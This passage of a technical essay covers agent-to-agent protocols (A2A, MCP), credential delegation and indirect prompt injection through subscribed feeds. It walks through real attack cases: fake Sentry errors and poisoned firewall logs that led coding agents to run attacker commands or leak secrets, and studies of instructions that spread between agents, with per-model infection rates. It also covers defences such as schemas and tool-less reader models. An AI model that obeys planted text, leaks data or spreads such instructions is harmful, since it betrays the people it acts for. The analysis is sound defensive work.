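The server may answer a simple question with a single message. Otherwise it creates a task with an id and returns the task. The specification is inconsistent about when this reply comes. Its description of the send operation requires an immediate reply, but under its default settings the server waits until the task ends or needs something from the client. Ghumare describes the waiting behaviour and suspects it is the cause whenever an agent's calls time out. A client can avoid the ambiguity by setting `returnImmediately` to true.

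If the reply gets lost, the firm can ask the server for a list of its tasks and look for the missing one, or it can send the request again. The server may use the `messageId` to recognise a repeat, but it doesn't have to, so orders still need the kind of reference number described earlier for repeated tool calls.

### From submitted to completed

An A2A task is always in one of nine states. In messages, each name begins with `TASK_STATE_`.

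| State | Meaning | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `SUBMITTED` | The server has acknowledged the task | The request is in the supplier's queue |
| `WORKING` | The agent is processing it | The agent is checking the warehouse |
| `INPUT_REQUIRED` | The agent needs more information | It asks whether two deliveries would be acceptable |
| `AUTH_REQUIRED` | The agent needs a credential or an approval | It needs permission to use a hospital's loading bay |
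| `COMPLETED` | The agent reports success | The quote is ready |
| `FAILED` | The task ended with an error | The warehouse system was down |
| `CANCELED` | Someone cancelled it in time | The buyer found gloves elsewhere |
| `REJECTED` | The agent declined the task | The supplier doesn't deliver to that region |
| `UNSPECIFIED` | The state is unknown | The harness should fetch the task again |

A completed, failed, cancelled or rejected task accepts no more messages. If the buyer decides afterwards that the firm needs 600 boxes, the purchasing agent has to start a new task. A request to cancel may also come too late, since the supplier might already have booked the lorry.

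The purchasing agent can follow a task by polling, streaming or webhook. A stream begins with the whole task and continues with status changes and pieces of the result, in the order the server generated them. If the connection breaks, the client can subscribe to the task again and will first receive the task's current state. If the task ended while the client was disconnected, the new subscription fails and the client has to fetch the finished task instead. An MCP client that reopens a `subscriptions/listen` stream has to make a separate read to get the current state.

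Progress messages sent while a client is disconnected may be permanently lost. Under the specification, clients should not rely on messages for critical information, and servers should deliver results as artifacts. For example, if the supplier's agent mentions in a progress message that the only gloves in stock aren't sterile, a purchasing agent that was offline at that moment might never receive this information, even though the quote itself later arrives intact.

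With a webhook, the supplier's server sends the same updates to the address in the request, along with the secret the firm supplied. The secret shows who is calling but, unlike the HMAC codes described earlier, doesn't show whether the message has been altered. The server must attempt each delivery at least once and may give up after that. The purchasing firm should therefore set a deadline and fetch the task itself if it has heard nothing by then.

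The finished output is an artifact, which has an id, usually a name, and one or more parts of the same kinds used in messages. In this case it might contain structured data giving a price of $3,900 and a Thursday delivery, plus a link to a PDF of the quote. Long artifacts can arrive in pieces, with the last one marked.

A2A has a signature field for cards but none for artifacts. If the purchasing firm wants proof of the $3,900 offer to show a third party, the supplier has to put a signed document inside the artifact.

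### What the other side can't see

Through A2A, the purchasing agent sees the supplier's agent's declared skills, the task's status and the result, but not that agent's instructions, memory, tools or reasoning.

This protects both firms. The supplier's agent may look up cost prices, other customers' reservations and discount rules to prepare the quote, and none of that has to leave the supplier. The purchasing agent can ask for a quote without revealing its budget or other suppliers' offers. Either firm can switch to a different model without asking the other.

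The purchasing firm can't check how the supplier's agent reached its answer. The agent may have taken a Thursday delivery date from the carrier's timetable or guessed it from earlier orders. It may have handed part of the job to another company's agent. It may also have found a cheaper glove and left it out of its answer because it works for the seller.

An extension could recover some of this. One of the specification's examples attaches citations to an artifact, giving each source's title, authors, address and relevant text. The purchasing firm could compare the artifact with a public source, but it couldn't open a record in the supplier's private warehouse system, so a citation of that record would only add another claim it couldn't check. Even a genuine citation doesn't prove that the agent used the source.

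The firm can still check results. If it compares the promised and actual dates of 50 deliveries and finds that every one was on time, it has some evidence that the agent is reliable. But an agent that fails independently on 5.8% of orders would still produce 50 on-time deliveries in a row about one time in twenty (0.942⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05). The calculation also assumes that the agent stays the same, which the firm can't verify either.

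### Tasks with an end and feeds without one

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) also supports tasks through an optional extension, whose proposal is now Final. A server can answer a tool call with a task instead of a result, deciding for each call, but only if the client has declared support for the extension. The client then polls for the task's status, preferably at the interval the server suggests. It can also subscribe to the task through `subscriptions/listen`. Task notifications contain the whole task, including any final result, whereas resource notifications only signal that something has changed.

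| | A2A task | MCP task | Standing feed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Begins with | A message to another agent | A tool call | A subscription |
| States | Nine | Five: working, input required, completed, failed, cancelled | None |
| More input | Another message | Answers to specific requests from the server | Usually none |
| If the client loses the id | It can ask for a list of its tasks | It can't ask for a list | It can subscribe again |
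| Produces | Artifacts | The tool's usual result | Events |
| Ends | When the task finishes | When the task finishes or expires | When someone stops it or it expires |

A client that loses its task ids can find them again by listing its tasks in A2A, but not in MCP. A2A can offer this list because its servers have to log clients in and show each one only the tasks it may see. Many MCP servers can't reliably tell which tasks belong to which caller, especially now that the protocol has no sessions, so a list could expose one firm's work to another. An MCP client should therefore save its task ids somewhere that survives a crash.

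The purchasing firm's harness should also read a task's result before treating the order as settled, because a "completed" status doesn't guarantee that the order succeeded. In MCP, a task is completed if the tool ran and returned a result, even if that result reports an error. If the supplier's reservation tool runs normally and reports that it couldn't reserve any gloves, the status is still "completed". The "failed" status covers protocol-level errors. In A2A, "completed" is supposed to mean success, but the supplier's agent judges its own work.

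In principle, a developer could build a feed from a single A2A task that asks the supplier's agent to report stock changes until someone cancels it. The agent could add each report to one long artifact, which a client could fetch again after an interruption. But A2A has no cursor for fetching only the new reports. At one report every five minutes, the artifact would contain 8,640 reports after 30 days, and a client that missed the last two would have to download the whole artifact.

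Results are also easier for the subscriber to check when they come from a task. The purchasing agent asked for 500 boxes by Friday, so ordinary code can compare the quote with the request and reject a quote for 50 boxes or for delivery on Monday. Events in a feed aren't responses to a particular request, so the firm has to write its own rules for which events are plausible.

### Passing permission down a chain

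The supplier's agent has only prepared a quote so far. Someone has to give the purchasing agent permission before it can place an order, and the supplier may need part of that permission to arrange the delivery.

The shortcut is to paste an API key into the purchasing agent's settings. According to MCP's roadmap, existing servers rely on pasted keys and long-lived tokens (a token is data that shows what its holder may do). Anyone who copies the key can use it until somebody revokes it. The supplier also can't tell whether a person or an agent made a request.

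OAuth's token exchange, defined in the internet standard RFC 8693, allows a more careful arrangement. Suppose a buyer at the firm wants the purchasing agent to order the gloves, and the supplier's sales agent will book delivery through a carrier's agent.

First, the buyer logs in and authorises the purchasing agent to spend up to $5,000 with this supplier. The firm's authorisation server issues a token recording this permission. Second, the platform that runs the purchasing agent issues a short-lived token that identifies the agent itself, so it doesn't have to use the buyer's password.

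Third, the purchasing agent sends both tokens to an authorisation server and receives a new one that works only at the supplier and expires within minutes. The new token identifies both the buyer and the purchasing agent acting for them.

Fourth, the supplier's agent needs to book a delivery. It exchanges the token it received for one that works only at the carrier and covers one delivery. If it forwarded the original token instead, the carrier could use it to order gloves in the buyer's name.

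| Permission | Works at | Allows | Names |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Buyer's approval | The purchasing firm | Spending up to $5,000 with the supplier | The buyer |
| Purchasing agent's token | The supplier | Ordering 500 boxes for up to $5,000 | The buyer and the purchasing agent |
| Supplier's agent's token | The carrier | One delivery for order 5521 | The buyer, the supplier's agent and, as history, the purchasing agent |

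The authorisation server has to apply a rule that gives the new token fewer rights than the old one, and a badly configured server could issue the supplier's agent a token that covers every delivery. The carrier also has to trust whoever issued the token. That is simple inside one company, but here three companies have to agree on whose tokens to accept and what they mean.

A2A leaves all of this to OAuth and similar systems, but it does let an agent ask for a missing permission during a task. If the carrier's agent needs approval to use a hospital's loading bay, it sets its task to `AUTH_REQUIRED`. The supplier's agent can then set its own task to the same state, and the purchasing agent can ask the buyer. By then the request has passed through two other companies' agents, so the buyer needs to see which agent is requesting the permission and for what, preferably in a form that no model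 has rewritten.

The A2A Protocol specification recommends sending the resulting credential directly to the agent that requested it. If the credential goes back down the chain in A2A messages, every agent along the way can read it unless the sender encrypts it. Ghumare adds that the `AUTH_REQUIRED` state doesn't authorise anything by itself, and that an agent shouldn't assume a credential granted during one interruption also covers later requests in the same task.

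### A confused deputy at the supplier

A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using its own authority on their behalf. Norm Hardy described the problem in 1988 with the example of a compiler that had permission to write in a system directory. A user without that permission told the compiler to write its debugging output to the billing file, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

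The same thing can happen in the glove chain. Suppose the supplier gives its sales agent one permanent credential for the carrier. Because the agent serves every customer, the credential lets it change any delivery the supplier has booked. Delivery 8841 contains the purchasing firm's gloves. A rival firm, also a customer, has its agent send the supplier's agent a task to redirect delivery 8841 to the rival's warehouse.

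The supplier checks the rival's login, which is valid. The supplier's agent passes the request to the carrier's agent with its own credential. The carrier checks that credential, which is also valid, and the supplier is allowed to redirect delivery 8841. The gloves go to the rival, although nobody has stolen a password or forged a signature.

The supplier's agent is the confused deputy. When it switched to its own credential, the rival's name was lost, so the carrier checked what the supplier may do instead of what the rival may do. An ordinary program can contain the same mistake, but a developer can fix it with one check on who owns the delivery. A language model that decides from the wording of a request might redirect deliveries correctly a thousand times and then accept a plausible story about a mix-up.

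With token exchange, the supplier's agent would swap the rival's token for one that covers only the rival's own deliveries, so the carrier would refuse to move delivery 8841. But if the new token only allowed its holder to "change deliveries" on the rival's behalf, the carrier would still need to look up whose delivery 8841 was.

The supplier's agent also must not be able to choose the stronger credential. If it keeps the permanent one for its own work, such as rebooking lorries overnight, a persuasive message could lead it to use that credential for a customer's request. The harness should select the credential in ordinary code, based on whose task is running, and keep both credentials out of the model's context window.

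### Agent identity in MCP

The login rules in the Model Context Protocol (MCP) were written for a person who approves access in a browser. According to MCP's blog post on the August roadmap, callers are increasingly agents that run in the cloud, act for a user who isn't present, or pass narrower rights to other agents.

According to *AI AgentTrust & Governance* (2026), extensions introduced in November 2025 let a machine log in with its own credentials and let companies apply central policies. A 2026 Model Context Protocol roadmap post left further identity proposals, already in review, outside the core maintainers' priorities. The August roadmap later made them a priority, but in mid-November the working group responsible for them was still forming.

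The plan combines several existing technologies. Workload Identity Federation, proposed for MCP in SEP-1933, would let a server accept the short-lived identity token that a cloud platform gives an agent. DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession) ties a token to a private key, so a thief who copies only the token can't use it. DPoP wouldn't stop the confused deputy problem, because the supplier's agent legitimately holds both the token and the key.

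The Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant (ID-JAG) carries a user's identity from one login system to another. The purchasing firm's login system could send the supplier's authorisation server a signed statement about the buyer. The supplier's server could then issue its own token if the supplier had agreed to trust the firm's system. The plan also includes RFC 8693 token exchange.

These pieces come from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) or depend on work there. Token exchange and DPoP are published standards, but ID-JAG is still a draft. *AI AgentTrust & Governance* reports that the draft had reached version 4 in May 2026. MCP's maintainers plan to coordinate with the IETF's OAuth group and its WIMSE group, which works on the identity of programs that run across several systems.

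*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo et al., 2026) applies the OAuth and WIMSE work to agents in general and proposes best practices instead of a new protocol. It is an informational draft that expires on 7 January 2027, so it doesn't bind anyone. Companies can use token exchange now, but they have to settle the details among themselves. MCP's roadmap describes its plans as current thinking, not firm commitments.

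### Fifteen clean versions

A valid signature on an agent card, like one on an event, proves only who signed it and that nobody has changed it since. Ghumare treats trusting the organisation behind the key as a separate decision. The supplier can sign a false description of a skill, or a true description of an agent that does the job badly, and the signature doesn't guarantee how the agent will behave later.

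The postmark-mcp case shows how a program's behaviour can change. The package, published on the public JavaScript registry npm, let AI assistants send email through Postmark, an email delivery service. Koi, the security company that found the problem, reports that the first 15 versions worked as advertised. Version 1.0.16 added a line that sent a blind copy of every email to the developer's server. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* dates that version to 17 September 2025, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails* dates Koi's report to 25 September.

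Koi's estimate of the damage is much weaker than its account of the code. Koi starts from 1,500 downloads a week, guesses that 20% were in active use, counts each as an organisation, and arrives at about 300 organisations and 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day. ThaiCERT puts total downloads before the package's removal at just over 1,643, so the weekly rate can't have lasted long. One developer can also install a package several times, so the number of downloads isn't the number of organisations. Koi sells a product that blocks packages like this one.

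Postmark states that the package impersonated it and that it had never published an MCP server on npm before the incident, so users who required Postmark's own signature would have rejected the package from the first version. But users who only checked that each update came from the same person would have accepted the malicious version, 1.0.16. The developer published under his real name, and his signature would have been as valid on that version as on 1.0.15.

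The clean versions were also weak evidence about the next one. A long record of good behaviour can show that a program rarely fails by accident, because accidents happen at a roughly steady rate, but it is much weaker evidence about deliberate changes, which the developer can make at any time. Postmark believes the developer used the early versions to build trust. Koi leaves his motive open and suggests that he may have run into money trouble or received an offer.

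Koi could find the added line because the package ran on users' own computers, where anyone could compare the new code with the old. Users who stayed on version 1.0.15 were safe. The supplier's A2A agent runs on the supplier's servers, so the purchasing firm can neither compare versions nor stay on an old one. The supplier can replace the model, its instructions or its data without changing the signed card.

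The purchasing firm does control what it sends. The email package received every message in full because it sent them, but the supplier's agent needs only a product code, a quantity, an address and a date to prepare a quote. If the firm leaves out its contracts and its competitors' prices, the supplier's agent can't leak them, even if its behaviour changes later.

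## How a subscribed output can carry instructions

Sending a supplier's agent less data limits what that agent can leak, but the purchasing agent still has to read what comes back. The same model reads the purchasing agent's feeds and decides what to order, so anyone who can get a sentence into a feed can attempt an indirect prompt injection, in which an agent follows planted text as an instruction. A subscription makes this easier because the publisher delivers the text to the agent.

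### Text that nobody asked for

An instruction hidden on a web page has no effect until an agent opens the page, and the attacker can only guess which pages the purchasing agent will open. With a feed, the attacker puts the instruction somewhere the publisher already reads. If the publisher includes it in the feed, every subscriber receives it, even firms the attacker has never heard of.

A firm may think hard before it lets an agent place orders, yet readily connect the same agent to a news feed. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) argues that reading can be the more dangerous operation in systems that run on a language model. Even though the agent can only read the feed, text in it can influence anything the agent has permission to do, including placing orders.

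A subscription can also start work when no person is present. Elad Meged of Novee Security tested coding agents that start automatically when an outsider proposes a change to a project. Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* (2026) describes how an agent reads the tidy bug report submitted with the proposal, takes commands from it, gets them approved and posts their output in the discussion thread. The project's maintainer reads the exchange the next morning.

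Meged ran the attack against code repositories belonging to Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, using the companies' default configurations, and Anthropic's agent leaked secrets. He mostly blames the harness. One check approved a command because it looked safe, and a later step published the output by default, though neither decision was wrong on its own. Anthropic fixed each hole he reported, and he kept finding new ones. His employer sells this kind of testing, but Anthropic paid bounties for the findings, so it evidently accepted them.

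### A planted review

An honest publisher may pass on instructions that someone else wrote. Suppose someone who wants to sell more brand B gloves posts a review of brand A on a retailer's website. Most of the review complains about tearing, but one sentence advises any software that buys gloves to switch to brand B. The commercial news product collects such reviews for its daily summary of medical supplies, and the purchasing agent subscribes to that summary.

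| Where the text is | Wording | Apparent author |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Retailer's website | Brand A tears, and purchasing software should switch to brand B | An anonymous customer |
| News product's working notes | Customers report tearing and recommend brand B | Several customers |
| Published summary | After reports of tearing, buyers should move open orders to brand B | The news vendor |
| Purchasing agent's notes | Brand A is unreliable, so order brand B | The purchasing agent |

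The news product's model could pass on the reviewer's recommendation without obeying the reviewer, by summarising the recommendation and leaving out who made it. If the model had written "one anonymous reviewer recommends brand B", the purchasing agent would at least have had a reason to discount the advice.

The checks described earlier don't help once the summary arrives. The webhook's signature is valid because the news vendor did send the message. A filter for commands addressed to AI systems misses the instruction because it is worded as ordinary trade advice. If the purchasing agent then saves the advice in its notes, the notes don't record that it came from the vendor.

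Rewriting can also stop an attack. A model that condenses 300 reviews into four sentences will probably drop one odd recommendation, though an attacker could post the same claim in 40 reviews. Text that tells each agent to copy it onward is more vulnerable to rewriting, since a summary may keep the claim and omit the request to repeat it.

### Fake errors in Sentry

Sentry is a service that collects error reports from websites and apps. In June 2026, the security company Tenet Security showed that outsiders could use it to send instructions to coding agents (*A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent*, 2026). A website that uses Sentry has a public key in its code that lets visitors' browsers report errors, so anyone can copy the key and report an error that never happened. Tenet's fake errors included a command in a section that looked like Sentry's own advice on fixing the problem.

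Later, a developer asks a coding agent to fix the outstanding errors. The agent fetches them through Sentry's MCP server, mistakes the planted section for genuine guidance and runs the command with the developer's permissions. The command could collect passwords and cloud keys from the developer's machine. Nobody has broken into Sentry, and the company has authorised every connection involved.

Tenet found 2,388 organisations exposed to the attack, but this is not the number of successful hijackings. In what Tenet calls controlled testing, more than 100 agents acted on the fake errors. According to Hackread's *Agentjacking*, AI assistants at over 100 organisations ran Tenet's own validation code, so the tests seem to have reached real companies' agents. Muncaster (2026), in *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents*, reports an 85% success rate across Claude Code, Cursor and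 Codex. Some agents ran the code even after their users had told them to ignore untrusted data.

The 85% is hard to interpret because neither Muncaster nor The Next Web's *Agentjacking* gives the number of attempts. If the 100 agents were the successes, there would have been about 118 attempts, but nobody says the two figures belong together. Tenet also sells protection against hijacked agents. Its evidence is enough to show that the attack works on widely used products, but not to estimate how often it would work for someone else.

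Tenet told Sentry about the problem on 3 June. According to The Next Web, Sentry acknowledged it and added a filter for one specific string of text, but declined to fix the root cause, calling it "technically not defensible". An attacker can get around such a filter by rewording the text. Sentry does have a point, because its service has to accept errors from strangers' browsers, and a real error message can contain almost anything. Support tickets and other places where strangers can write have the same problem. CPO Magazine's *Over 100 AI Coding Agents Taken Over Via New “Agentjacking” Attack* notes that it's unclear whether any real attacker has used the technique.

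In Tenet's demonstration, a developer started the work, so the agent requested the data rather than subscribing to it. If new errors triggered the agent automatically, the attacker wouldn't need to wait for a developer to ask, and there might be nobody watching when the command ran.

Tenet's follow-up in August more closely resembles the planted review. Sentry has an AI agent, Seer, that reads error reports and proposes fixes. SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad* describes how Seer read a fake report and adopted the planted fix as its own. A coding agent that trusted Seer then ran the attacker's code. The diagnosis it received from Seer gave no sign that the attacker had written the fix.

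The same research included a test on Cloudflare, whose firewall blocked a malicious request and recorded its text word for word in a log. When an analyst asked Claude Code to review the log, Claude Code followed the instructions in the request and redirected the company's domain in nine of ten attempts. SecurityWeek gives no success rate for the attack through Seer. Infosecurity Magazine's *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls* reports that half of the Fortune 500 are vulnerable. That seems to be roughly the share of those companies that use Cloudflare or Datadog (another service Tenet attacked), but a customer is vulnerable only if it also lets an agent read the logs and act on them.

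### From agent to agent

An instruction can do more damage if each agent that follows it also passes it on. Lee and Tiwari's "Prompt Infection" (2024), which *Prompt Injection 2.0* (2025) summarises, showed that a prompt could copy itself from one language model to another in a system of connected agents.

"Here Comes the AI Worm", by Cohen, Bitton and Nassi, used email assistants that stored incoming messages and retrieved them when writing new ones. An assistant that retrieved a malicious message could copy it into the next email along with private information. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives figures from a later version of the study, which used 2,000 emails from 20 Enron employees. In one configuration, about one in five generated messages compromised a new assistant. Over 20 successive assistants, the malicious prompt's success rate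 stayed near 100% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and fell to 64% with Gemini 1.5 Pro.

Those models are now old, and the email system did much of the copying itself by storing messages word for word. Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents would adopt an idea and choose to spread it in *Mind Viruses*. They gave one agent in a six-agent coding team a system prompt that promoted a belief, and allowed it only to send messages. They counted another agent as infected if its memory file clearly advocated the belief at the end. Another language model had written and improved the prompts over many rounds, keeping the ones that spread best.

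Harmless beliefs, such as a devotion to whales, spread more easily than harmful ones. A prompt promoting AI supremacy worked on Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and a Qwen model, but Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 resisted it. Beliefs spread much less when the first agent could reach the rest of the team only through one other agent.

The second experiment used pairs of agents that met briefly and then lost their conversation history. An instruction could survive only in files, so each newly infected agent had to save it and raise it with the next agent it met. Some instructions, including one to run an installation script from an unknown source, spread at a steady rate over many meetings. The successful ones told each agent to copy the text exactly. Without exact copying, the message often changed, as when a claim about American dominance turned into a remark about the computers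 the agents ran on.

Agents that saved the text in the file their harness loads into the system prompt infected the next agent in 55% of meetings, compared with 17% for agents that saved it elsewhere. A purchasing agent that writes lessons from its feeds into its own standing instructions would be making the more dangerous choice.

*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) studied assistants that never exchange messages. Each works for one person and has a private memory, but the people share files that their assistants read and write. The researchers simulated 36 such workplaces and households, with 3 to 12 assistants each, and planted instructions in one file. They had used other simulations to develop a separate version of the instructions for each of four models, and didn't adjust it afterwards. They ran every simulation twice per model.

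| Model | Runs where at least one assistant adopted the planted goal | Runs where it reached a fourth assistant in a chain | Average share of assistants that adopted it | Chance of adoption after reading an affected file |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 80% | 24% | 38% | 69% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 78% | 44% | 47% | 76% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 99% | 61% | 85% | 94% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100% | 76% | 98% | 100% |

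Many chains with the two most susceptible models stopped only because the simulation ended. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 98% of assistants adopted the goal, but only 71% also kept usable instructions for spreading it.

The planted text told assistants to send every file they wrote to a service run by the attacker, which put a complete new copy of the instructions into the file. Between 96% and 100% of infected assistants sent files there, which also let the attacker read them. The researchers stress that an assistant had to write the goal into a new file before the service could restore the rest. But repairing the text at every step prevents the drift that Papadopoulos and colleagues saw, so the figures in the table don't apply to agents without access to such a service.

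### A simple model of spread

Whether an instruction dies out depends on how many agents each infected agent goes on to infect. A rough estimate is

R = k × p

where k is the number of subscribers each agent has, and p is the chance that each subscriber acts on the text and passes it on.

Suppose every agent has eight subscribers. If p is 0.05, then R is 8 × 0.05 = 0.4. One infected agent leads to 0.4 others on average, those lead to 0.16 more, and the total comes to about 1.7 agents, including the first. If p is 0.2, R is 1.6 and the text can keep spreading, with an average of 10.5 newly infected agents at the fifth step. Even then, there is a 17% chance that none of the first agent's eight subscribers passes it on (0.8⁸), and about a 30% chance that the text dies out at some stage.

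The chance p is the chance that the subscriber's harness shows the text to the model, the model adopts it, and the agent repeats it in something its own subscribers receive. If the chances of these steps are 80%, 50% and 50%, p is 0.2. In the file-sharing experiments, repeating the text was the less likely step. Infected assistants put the goal into 69% of the files they wrote, but GPT-5.6 Luna and Kimi-K2.6 did so only about half as often.

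Papadopoulos and colleagues express the same threshold in terms of meetings, with a text tending to spread when each agent meets more than 1/p others. The average of their two infection rates, weighted by how common each kind of agent was, gives a p of about 0.5, so just over two meetings per agent would be enough in their setup.

A feed can be unsafe even when R is low. Suppose the news product has 2,000 subscribers and none of them publishes anything. A planted recommendation can't spread beyond them, so R is zero after the first step. But if 5% of the subscribers act on it, 100 firms still place a bad order.

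### Where the model breaks down

The formula assumes that no subscriber already has the text. In a real federation, many feeds share subscribers, so an infected agent often sends the text to agents that already have it, which slows the spread. But overlap also exposes an agent to the text more than once. If an agent has a 20% chance of adopting the text each time it receives it, and the chances are independent, receiving it from three publishers raises the overall chance to 49%.

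The chances often won't be independent, because many subscribers run the same model. In an extreme case, all eight subscribers use one model, and a given text works on either all of them or none. If one text in five works, R still averages 1.6, but the chance of affecting all eight is one in five, compared with about 1 in 390,000 (0.2⁸) for independent subscribers.

An attacker can also try many texts on their own copy of the model and send only one that works, which would bring p close to 1 and R close to 8. Instances with different instructions and tasks will behave a little less uniformly, but a p measured with one text is still a poor guide to what a patient attacker could achieve with another.

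*Share-Borne AI Virus* tested a similar case, in which every assistant in a simulation ran the same model and the researchers had tailored the text to that model. In larger simulations with 30 assistants and three planted files, each assistant infected early on went on to infect an average of 1.3 to 2.1 others. A mixed group of models would probably give a lower figure, though some texts work on more than one model. Papadopoulos and colleagues developed most of their action-spreading texts on Claude Haiku 4.5 and found that they usually worked on Gemini 3 Flash too.

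Individual agents also differ widely from the average. In the same larger simulations, 53% of infected assistants infected nobody, while the most active 20% caused 69% of the onward infections. The three that spread the text furthest were each the most widely read assistant in their run. One file kept infecting new readers for 41 time steps and accounted for 22 of the 30 infections in its run. A news product with thousands of subscribers can therefore spread instructions to many more agents than the average k suggests, and an old item in its archive can reach a new subscriber long after the others have dealt with it.

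### Resistance and real conditions

Some recent models resist these attacks well, but more capable models aren't reliably more resistant. In the paired-agent experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to spread the instructions even when they were in its system prompt, and it warned the other agent about them. Gemini 3.1 Pro was also very resistant. GPT-5.4 had resisted the AI supremacy prompt, but it was about as easy to infect as Claude Haiku 4.5 when the text asked for an action.

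Simple changes also helped a lot. A short warning about self-spreading ideas gave agents nearly complete protection, even when the researchers tried to develop new texts to overcome it. Agents with a job to do spread the text less, mostly because the work distracted them from passing it on. A heavy workload may therefore make a purchasing agent less likely to spread the text, but it wouldn't stop the agent from acting on it.

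OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) reports that the company's latest models score so high on commonly used tests of resistance to prompt injection that the tests can no longer separate good models from better ones. OpenAI also trained an attacking model, GPT-Red, and found that the company's earlier models were highly vulnerable to it. So a good score on a fixed test is weak evidence of safety against an attacker who adapts. In a December 2025 post quoted by Fortune (2025), OpenAI wrote that prompt injection was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

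Stronger models may mainly make attacks more expensive to develop. The file-sharing researchers needed 4,002 test jobs to find a text that spread among GPT-5.6 Luna assistants. They stopped their search against Grok 4.6 after 571 jobs because of the cost, when about one run in five reached a second assistant. They note that Luna had looked similar at a comparable stage. Two searches, one of them unfinished, can't establish a trend. But once an attacker finds a text that spreads, it can carry many different goals without further work.

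The test settings also differ from real feeds. Papadopoulos and colleagues' closest setup to a subscription was a simulated social network, where the text had to travel through posts. The same search method failed there. The agents treated posts as less trustworthy than direct messages, unrelated posts diluted the text, and reposts weakened it further. The researchers got moderate spread on Gemini 3 Flash only by adding a conventional computer virus that overwrote the agent's instructions.

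Attempts have also occurred outside the laboratory. *Share-Borne AI Virus* cites a count of 506 posts with planted instructions in 72 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. It also cites an OpenAI report that self-copying injections appeared during adversarial training of its models but had no effect outside simulated tools. Papadopoulos and colleagues searched Moltbook for successful cases and found several attempts, but no evidence that any had spread widely. This may be partly because few agents have other agents as regular readers. The companies that Reid and colleagues spoke to rarely connected their agents by design, so k is probably small for most business agents today, and it will rise as firms add subscriptions.

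## Limiting what a subscribed output can cause

A subscriber can limit the effects of a message without knowing whether the message is honest. The purchasing firm may never find out that a news summary began as a planted review, but it can decide in advance that no news summary will change a supplier, a price or a bank account, and its ordering software can enforce that in ordinary code. Trying to recognise bad messages is less dependable. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) cites tests in which attackers who adapted to filter-type defences easily got past them. The drawback of limiting effects is that a rule that blocks a planted recommendation also blocks a correct one.

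### Private data, untrusted content and a way out

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to summarise some emails and send the summary to a manager. One of the emails tells the agent to send the top message in the mailbox to an outside address. The leak can happen only if the agent can read private data, reads text that an attacker can influence, and can act or send something out.

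The purchasing agent meets all three, and the firm could remove any of them at a price.

| Condition | In the purchasing agent | How to remove it | What the firm loses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Private data | Contracts and negotiated prices | Give the news feed to an instance that can't open contracts | That instance can't compare a reported price with the firm's own |
| Untrusted content | News summaries and notes in stock events | Accept only numbers and codes | Warnings that need a sentence |
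| A way to act or send | Orders, emails and web requests | Let the instance that reads the news only make suggestions to a person | Orders at night |

A bad order needs only two of the conditions, planted text and the power to order. Keeping contracts away from the news feed would therefore prevent a leak of prices but not a switch to brand B gloves. Splitting the agent in two also helps little if the instance that reads the news can write free text to the instance that places orders, because that text can include the planted advice.

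### Numbers and codes instead of sentences

A schema is a fixed description of the fields a message may contain and the values each may take. For stock events, the purchasing firm could accept a product code from a list of 500, a number of boxes from 0 to 50,000, and one of four status codes. The harness copies those three fields into a new record and discards the rest of the message before it reaches any model.

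Such a record can hold about 27 bits (9 for the product, 16 for the boxes and 2 for the status), while a 200-character free-text note can hold about 1,300. An attacker who controls the record can choose a false number but can't fit an instruction into it. Costa and colleagues rank types of output in the same way, from a yes-or-no answer to a choice from a fixed list to free text. A firm's policy can then let a yes-or-no answer from an untrusted source influence an action while barring free text from that source from doing so.

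The firm loses any information the schema's designer didn't foresee. If the only gloves in stock aren't sterile and the schema has no code for that, the firm discards the warning along with the note. It can add a code later, or send a person any event that includes a note. But the news product consists almost entirely of sentences, so treating it like the stock feed would discard most of what the firm pays for.

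A schema also does not catch a false value of the right type. A false report of 3,000 boxes passes every check, so the firm still needs its cap on order size.

### A reader without tools

For text that the firm does want to use, it can run two models, a planner that chooses the actions but never receives the text, and a reader that processes the text but has no tools. Simon Willison called this the Dual LLM pattern in 2023.

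In the purchasing firm, the planner could ask the reader whether a news summary reports a recall of any product the firm buys, and permit only a product code or "none" as the answer. If the summary contains an instruction to email the firm's contracts to a stranger, the reader can't follow it because it can't send email, and the restriction on its answers keeps it from passing the instruction on. When the firm wants a longer answer, such as a summary for the weekly report, the harness stores it in a variable. The planner doesn't need to read the variable to tell the harness to insert it into the report.

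This adds a second model call and makes some tasks awkward or impossible. For example, a planner that can't read a supplier's letter can't work out an unusual response to it.

The reader can also give a wrong answer, and the agent will act on it. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) studied this with agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. The planner wrote its whole plan in advance, including a routine step for closing cookie pop-ups. The researchers put a fake cookie pop-up inside an advertisement, the reader took it for a real one, and the agent clicked through to a site the attacker had chosen. The false observation selected a step already in the plan without adding any new instruction, which the researchers call branch steering. They tried checking the reader against the page's underlying code and against a second model, and found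 attacks that got past both checks.

A planted recall notice could do the same to the purchasing agent. If the plan includes ordering a substitute after a recall, the attacker can trigger that order, though they can't choose the supplier or the amount. The firm should therefore include only steps that would do tolerable harm if a false notice triggered them.

### Labels that follow the data

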